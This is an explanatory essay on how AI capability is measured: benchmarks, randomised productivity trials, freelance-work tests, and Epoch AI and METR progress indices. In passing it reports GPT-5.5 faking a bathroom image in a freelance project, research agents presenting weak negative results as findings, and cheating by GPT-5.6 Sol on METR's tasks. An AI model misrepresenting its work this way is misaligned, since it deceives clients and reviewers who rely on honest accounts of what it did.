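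The scores are for particular models on a fixed budget, and soon became a poor guide to what AI could do. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, with many of the solutions appearing in OpenAI's October release, according to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

### Ability where answers can be checked

Lean can reject a thousand bad proofs and keep the one that works, so pass@k is the right measure for proofs written in Lean. Few other kinds of work have such a checker. If a system gives legal advice that is wrong nine times out of ten, nobody can run a program to find the good answer. A record of solved conjectures is therefore a poor guide to how well a system would give legal advice.

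The choice of problems also limits what the results show about general mathematical ability. The conjectures in Epoch AI's benchmark reflect the tastes of Erdős and Bloom, and seven of them concern one type of number set. The 722 manuscripts cover a much wider range, including algebra, geometry and logic, and would be better evidence of general ability if most turned out to be correct.

First Proof, a project that uses questions from mathematicians' own unpublished research, tests whether models can succeed without Lean. In its second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and thirty expert referees reviewed the written proofs without knowing who had produced them. Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven of the problems received at least one passing grade. Models can therefore write research-level proofs that satisfy human experts, although the mathematicians who contributed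 these problems had already solved them and the proofs were short.

All of these tests start from a question that someone has already stated precisely. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that in much of research mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model came up with some of the questions in the October manuscripts, because they seem too specific for anyone at the company to have thought of. If so, the manuscripts may also be evidence that the model can find questions. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this.

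Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proofs fit that possibility, but they would also fit a more general ability that is easiest to demonstrate in mathematics. To find out which is true, researchers have to test the same models on work that no program can check.

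## Effects on real work

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean to reject bad answers. People have to explain the task to the model, check its output and fix the mistakes, and that effort can cancel the benefit. Researchers can measure whether a model helps by running a *randomised trial*, in which chance decides which tasks or people get AI. If people chose, they might use AI mainly on easy tasks, which would make it look more helpful than it is. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a difference in results too large to be luck is probably due to the AI.

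When the outcome is time, the effect is:

change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A result of −20% means that the work took a fifth less time with AI, and +20% means that it took a fifth more.

### Experienced programmers

METR ran such a trial with 16 experienced programmers in early 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The programmers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

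Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts did worse. Economists forecast an average time saving of 39%, and machine-learning researchers forecast 38%. The programmers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest (a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times), so their mistake was specifically about the effect of AI.

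Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the size of the projects, which averaged over a million lines of code, and the programmers' deep knowledge of them also contributed to the slowdown. Someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code might therefore have gained from the same tools.

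METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18%, with a range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, it estimates a 4% reduction, with a range from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both ranges include zero, so these results alone don't establish that AI saved time.

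METR considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%, but if the developer withholds two of those four tasks, the trial will measure only 12.5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

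METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than estimated, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the effect of newer models as "material acceleration". That is plausible, but part of the support comes from conversations with developers, and the first trial gives reason to distrust developers' beliefs about their own speed.

The same doubt applies to surveys. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean a 67% saving in time. Respondents estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

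### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Language models do well on written biology tests, and safety researchers worry that they could help beginners learn to make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks modeled on the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone.

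Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. If one more person in the AI group had succeeded, the rates would have been almost equal.

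Failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that AI would raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of 2.1, and even that ratio lies within the range. So few people succeeded that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting that doubling would need more than 400 people in each group. To show that AI makes no important difference, researchers need a range narrow enough to exclude every difference that would matter.

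Other measures from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did it about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

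Experts who know which terms to use write benchmark questions, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for one task, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The people who used the models most were no more likely to grow cells successfully, so more use alone might not have helped. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, since models and users' skills are both improving.

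### From more code to more software

A trial of single tasks doesn't show what happens to the work afterwards. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double the number of *pull requests* (proposed code changes) they merged into its projects within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

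AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with the same person's earlier output and with coworkers' output in the same month, and their main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times. The developers chose when to start using AI, so even this estimate could reflect other changes in how they worked. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at 14% and 18%, neither of which was statistically significant at the 5% level. The simplest method put it at 42%. He and colleagues argue that the stricter methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

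People can also meet a target for pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But longer pull requests don't prove that people did more work. In METR's first trial, programmers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take.

The extra code strained reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the reversal rate wouldn't reflect slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain.

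*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traced the gains from writing code to shipping it, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table gives its estimates for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

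| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 times |

A company that counted commits would report a 180% gain, while one that counted releases would report 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by bottlenecks. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. If x is the amount of code that arrives at a stage and h is the human effort there, both equal to 1 before AI, and if the two have equal weight, the stage's output is:

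output = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort are weighted equally, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but with any weights the gain has a ceiling until people spend more time on review or AI does some of the reviewing.

The estimate of 0.25 comes from the same shrinking gains it is meant to explain, so it doesn't independently confirm that people are the bottleneck. Gains would also shrink if much of the extra code were padding or not worth releasing. Data from four app marketplaces don't settle which explanation is right. New apps became more common in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or users haven't found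 them yet.

### Research without a fixed answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

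The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and neither changed its basic approach after the first ten hours. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own harness, had similar problems.

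The original authors, who reviewed the papers, knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Peer review is also inconsistent. When two NeurIPS committees have reviewed the same papers, they have disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Even so, such low scores from reviewers who know the question well are hard to dismiss. But Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers and didn't give human researchers the same six days. The original authors had taken months, so the result shows that the agents fell short of a conference standard, not that people would have done better in the same time. Lack of time or money doesn't fully explain the failures, because both agents finished early and spent less than half of their model budget.

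### Two tests of paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and web apps. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

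The best agent scored 2.5% at the launch in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest scores, from mid-2026: 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These agents had better harnesses than earlier ones, with a second agent to criticise each draft, so better models may account for only part of the rise. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the picture didn't match its 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch.

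Fable 5's success on 15.8% of projects doesn't yet make it cheaper than a freelancer. The projects were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, or $600 each on average. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. If it always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would cost about $950, and the client would still have to check which results were acceptable.

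On GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, models looked much closer to professionals. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) concluded in *GDPval* that the best models were "approaching industry experts" in the quality of their work. GPT-4o had matched or beaten professionals on only 13.7% of tasks, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*.

More recent GDPval scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In June 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.8 first, with a rating of 1890. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* explains that this rating comes from blind comparisons of pairs of answers. It isn't the share of tasks on which the model equals a professional, so it can't be compared with the model's 8.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

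The two benchmarks differ mainly in the kind of work they contain. In GDPval, models have to produce things like documents, slides and spreadsheets, which they can do largely by writing text and code. Many of the freelance projects require 3D, video or audio software, which agents still use badly. The freelance projects are also long, averaging more than 25 hours of professional work, so more parts can go wrong. But length is probably not the main reason for the low scores, because the agents did no worse on the projects that had taken professionals longest.

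Neither benchmark covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to go with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. An accountant who gets a complete brief and all the files doesn't have to find out what the client needs, which is normally part of the job.

### Why high scores may not lead to results

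A gap between test scores and results at work has two common explanations. The scores may overstate what models can do, in which case experts should reject much of the AI's work when they examine it. Or the models may be as capable as the scores suggest, but slow reviews, old habits and poor use hold back the benefit. In that case, experts should accept the work, and the benefit should grow as people learn to use the tools and reorganise around them.

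The research papers and freelance projects support the view that the scores are too high, at least for that kind of work. Experts reviewed the output and rejected most of it, so slow adoption can't explain the poor results. It also can't explain why METR's maintainers wouldn't merge some patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

For everyday programming, there is better evidence that other obstacles matter. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the estimated gain rose from 1.5 times after three months of AI use to 2 times after nine. AI adoption raised output by 44% in code projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the estimate was not statistically significant. That fits METR's finding that AI slowed people down in large, mature projects. The larger gain after nine months doesn't prove that practice was the cause, because the models were also improving.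 He and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by looking for jumps in output when new models came out, but found an equally large jump in a month with no new model.

Researchers could test the explanations more directly by having experts, who aren't told which work came from AI, judge a random sample of AI output before it reaches the usual reviewers. If the experts accept most of the AI work and it then waits weeks for approval, the organisation is the bottleneck. If they reject most of it, faster approval would put more bad work into use.

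### Revenue as evidence

AI companies' revenue can seem like better evidence than any benchmark, since customers who pay every month have a reason to care whether the product works. Leaked test questions can't inflate revenue, and revenue covers far more kinds of work than any benchmark. It is especially good evidence when customers keep paying after measuring their own results. The developers who turned down METR's $50 an hour because they didn't want to work without AI similarly gave up money to keep using it.

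Revenue still measures what customers expect or believe they are getting. The programmers in METR's first trial would presumably have paid for a tool they thought saved a fifth of their time, even though it slowed them down. Companies also buy AI as an experiment, or because managers have told everyone to use it.

Revenue growth is an even poorer guide to growth in usefulness. At the company with the pull-request target, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. The seller's revenue per developer therefore rose about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The spending may still have been sensible, because even a modest benefit could cover it. If an hour of a developer's time costs $100, the tool pays for itself by saving about nine hours a month, or roughly 5% of a full-time job.

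Revenue can also understate usefulness. Many people use free versions, and competition can push a tool's price far below what it is worth to the buyer. A company that sells a better model at half the old price may earn less while its customers get more done.

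## Measuring progress over time

Few benchmarks stay useful long enough to track several years of progress, so a long record has to combine several. Their scores can't simply be joined into one curve. A curve that ran from SWE-bench Verified to its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, would drop sharply even though the models had not got worse.

A point on one test may not represent the same improvement as a point on another, so raising the second curve until it meets the first doesn't make the two comparable. A slightly better model may gain 30 points on a benchmark whose items are mostly of similar difficulty, but only five on one whose items range from easy to nearly impossible.

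### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's solution is to estimate the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model together, from one large table of scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out this way of joining benchmarks, and the resulting scale is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI. It uses a formula from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

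C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a new one has a difficulty of 3, and α is 1 for both.

| | Old benchmark (D = 0) | New benchmark (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (C = 1) | 73% | 12% |
| Model B (C = 3) | 95% | 50% |

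Model B is two units ahead of A, but its lead is 22 points on the old benchmark and 38 on the new one. Suppose nobody had run B on the old benchmark. Model A's two scores would still be enough to calculate that the new benchmark is three units harder, and B's 50% on the new benchmark would then place it two units above A. Models tested on both benchmarks therefore link those tested on only one. A real calculation also has to estimate α for each benchmark, which requires many more models.

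The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable. The table lists some of the models that set a record when they were released. The values come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, except GPT-6 Astra's, which comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

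| Model | Release | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
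| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | No range given |

New scores can change the estimates for old models, so a model's estimate may differ by about a point between editions. Small leads also mean little. Fable 5's record was less than a point above GPT-5.5 Pro's, and each model's range is about six points wide.

Progress on the index has been faster since 2024. Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models, which began with o1-mini in September 2024, and another to the record-setting models without reasoning training. The reasoning line starts almost five points above the other and rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6. An earlier analysis, with data back to December 2021, dated the speed-up to April 2024 and estimated gains of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. Epoch AI warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the size of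 the speed-up is less certain than its direction.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and computer security. Skilled people first do the tasks so that METR can estimate how long each one takes a human. The models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures:

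chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and β is how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine the whole curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the formula makes the odds (h / t)^β, so

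(289 / 27)^β = 4, which gives β ≈ 0.585.

For a one-hour task, the odds of success are (289 / 60)^0.585, or about 2.5 to 1, which is a 71% chance. The model would therefore fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks, so a horizon of almost five hours doesn't mean it can be trusted with five-hour tasks.

METR released a larger set of tasks in January 2026. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* gives several doubling times for the 50% horizon, depending on which models the trend includes.

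| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

A one-year forecast could thus differ almost fivefold depending on the starting date. Later estimates of the doubling time have been longer than 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, or about sevenfold growth a year.

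In March 2026 METR made a correction that lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). If the horizon doubles every 89 days, a 20% cut amounts to about four weeks of progress, and it matters much less than the choice of starting date for the trend.

The larger problem is that METR's tasks are too easy for the newest models. In May, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. If the model completes most of even the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond the data. With Opus 4.5's value of β, raising the success rate on 16-hour tasks from 60% to 70% raises the horizon from 32 hours to 68 hours. How METR treats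 cheating can change the result even more, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether a bend comes from the models or the scale

A bend in a curve shows a change of pace only if equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal amounts of the quantity it is meant to measure. If the side of a square grows by a centimetre a day, a graph of its length is a straight line, while a graph of its area gets steeper. Both graphs are correct, so whether the square's growth is accelerating depends on which measure is used. Critics of capability scales argue that AI capability has no agreed unit, so the shape of a progress curve may result from the choice of scale.

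Time horizons seem safest from this objection because minutes are real units. If the people who did METR's tasks had taken twice as long, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. Treating minutes as units of capability, though, gives implausible results. After the correction, Opus 4.5's horizon was 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, was 719. That is an advance of 1.3 doublings, but in minutes it is larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, which is hard to believe. Harder tasks may take people disproportionately longer, in which case steady progress in difficulty would produce exponential growth in minutes.

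The horizon began growing faster in 2024, even when growth is counted in doublings. But METR's task set combines very short software tasks with much longer ones, and the acceleration came at about the point where models had mastered most of the short ones. If success on the long tasks responds more sharply to improvements in a model, a constant rate of improvement would look like an acceleration at that point. A single curve does seem to fit the two kinds of task badly. Counting every short task that Opus 4.6 failed as a success should raise its horizon, but instead lowers it by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

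The ECI depends more on modelling assumptions, since its units come from its formula. The formula assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and steepness. Other curves can fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. Benchmarks released since 2024 are also, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and more of them test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. The index may therefore have shifted towards the skills that reasoning models were trained for just as those models appeared.

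Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures: the ECI, METR's horizon (in doublings), an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results, used each curve to predict the next six months, then added another result and repeated this. On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, and the line for reasoning models was about two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

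A shift from other subjects to mathematics can't explain the bend in the mathematics index. But the index's newer tests are harder and steeper than its oldest one, so the other half of the objection still applies. WeirdML, a single benchmark, showed no bend, which is what the critics would expect. Another explanation, from Epoch AI, is that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained models for those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little data to detect a bend reliably.

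Progress in mathematics and programming still probably accelerated, because the apparent acceleration coincided with a change in training aimed at those skills. The size of the acceleration is much less certain, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it may not extend to work that a program can't check. The objection also doesn't cast doubt on the rise itself, since stretching the axis can change the shape of the curve but still leaves GPT-5 above GPT-4.

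Some useful comparisons depend only on the order of the models' scores, so stretching the scale wouldn't change them. For example, Kimi K3, an openly available model released in July 2026, has an ECI of 157.3. The first model to score that high was GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. Measurement error makes that figure uncertain, and the 90% range for Kimi K3's score corresponds to a lag of three to seven months.

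### Separating abilities from size

A single index also can't show which abilities have improved. Researchers can try to infer several abilities from a table of scores, much as psychologists infer traits from questionnaire answers. With language models, this tends to produce one dominant factor. It could be a general ability, a possibility Desai and colleagues raised when tests of different subjects ranked models alike. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the factor mostly reflects model size, because bigger models do better at nearly everything.

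Computer scientists have a rival method that predicts scores from size, or from a few numbers that summarise other scores. It treats each score as exact, so errors in the tests end up in the estimates of ability. Kearns combines the two approaches. In his model, size affects a set of abilities, and those abilities affect the scores, with some measurement error:

size → abilities → scores (with error)

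He fitted all three kinds of model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores. His version described the data more economically than the psychologists' method and no longer produced the dominant factor. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the computer scientists' method. The prediction result is more important, because an ability that exists only in the tests used to define it would not help much in predicting anything else.

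Kearns's method requires each model's size, which the developers of most leading models keep secret. Size is also a less reliable indicator of capability for current systems, because reasoning training can greatly improve a model without making it bigger. The method is therefore better suited to checking what a group of benchmarks measures than to tracking the newest models.

### What saturated tests still reveal

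When a benchmark is nearly saturated, most of the remaining information comes from a few hard items. Suppose two models score 93% and 96% on a 200-item test, and both solve the same 180 items. Of the other 20, one model solves six (30%) and the other solves twelve (60%). The three-point gap in their totals is therefore a 30-point gap on the only items that still separate them, though 20 items are too few to measure that gap well.

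Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express this idea as a formula for how well an item distinguishes the leading models:

discriminating power = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here, θ is the item's difficulty and c is the capability of the leading models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because an item that every model solves, or that none does, can't distinguish between models. The variable z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the item has leaked or developers have trained for it. As c rises, the easy items stop contributing, so the benchmark loses value even if nobody changes it.

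The last unsolved items on a benchmark are often the faulty ones, as they were on SWE-benchVerified, so the hard items are worth analysing separately only after experts have checked them.

Esposito and Zhang also argue that replacing hard items keeps getting more expensive, because few people can write questions at the limit of what models can do. Their model assumes this, and their supporting data come from micro1, a company that supplies expert labour. But the claim is plausible, given the expertise that FrontierMath's problems require. Anyone who can't afford new questions can still use an old test to see when a cheaper model reaches a level that once required the best one, or when an update has damaged an ability that the previous version had.

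### Agreement between independent measures

Every scale has its own distortions, so a trend is more credible when measures with different distortions agree. Three of Epoch AI's four measures showed an acceleration, but these are not three independent confirmations. The ECI and the mathematics index overlap in subject and come from the same organisation, and all three measures concentrate on work a program can check. Agreement is stronger evidence when other people choose the tasks and run the models.

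In September 2026, Lee, at Epoch AI, reported that GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but Fable 5.1 led the software engineering version by 167 to 164. In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the next versions of these models, which they reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was weak at software engineering. GDPx has 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law. Because different people using different tasks found the same weakness in two versions of Astra, a quirk of either test is an unlikely explanation.

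Different measures rank different models first. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on Artificial Analysis's index in November with a score of 65, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. That score can't be compared with an ECI of 166, because the scales use different units. Neither ranking has to be wrong. If one model is better at mathematics and another at programming, the overall winner depends on how heavily the index weights each subject.

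Forecasts are another check if forecasters record them before the results come in, since anyone can find a curve that fits past scores. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, fitted to data from before GPT-6 Astra's release, gives 165.3 for the day Astra came out, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. Astra's score of 166 was very close, but the range covers more than seven months of progress at the current rate, so only a large change of pace would have put the score outside it. For the end of 2026, the line gives 170, with a range of 166 to 176.

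METR's doubling times allow a similar test, because METR published them a week before Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026. GPT-5, released six months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 214 minutes. Doubling every 196 days from there would give a horizon of about 7 hours by February, and doubling every 89 days would give about 15 hours. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, which is closer to the faster trend, but a single estimate near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure isn't enough to show which trend is right.

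Expert panels have tended to predict too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark scores suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. This is evidence against the idea that experts merely repeat the industry's optimism. But these forecasts were about scores, which can also rise faster than expected when test questions leak or models are trained for a test's format.

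Some recent evidence about the pace of progress is harder to check. On 5 November METR, an organisation separate from Anthropic, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the website Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months and saw a significant risk of even faster acceleration. Its conclusion depends on data that only Anthropic can supply, including Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which covers unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

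An index can also rise without showing whether any model is good enough for a particular job. In November 2026, Kelly Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample of work, but the result fits the Remote Labor Index, on which clients would still have rejected most of the best agent's projects. No ECI score marks the point where a model becomes good enough for a particular job, so an employer has to test models on its own work.
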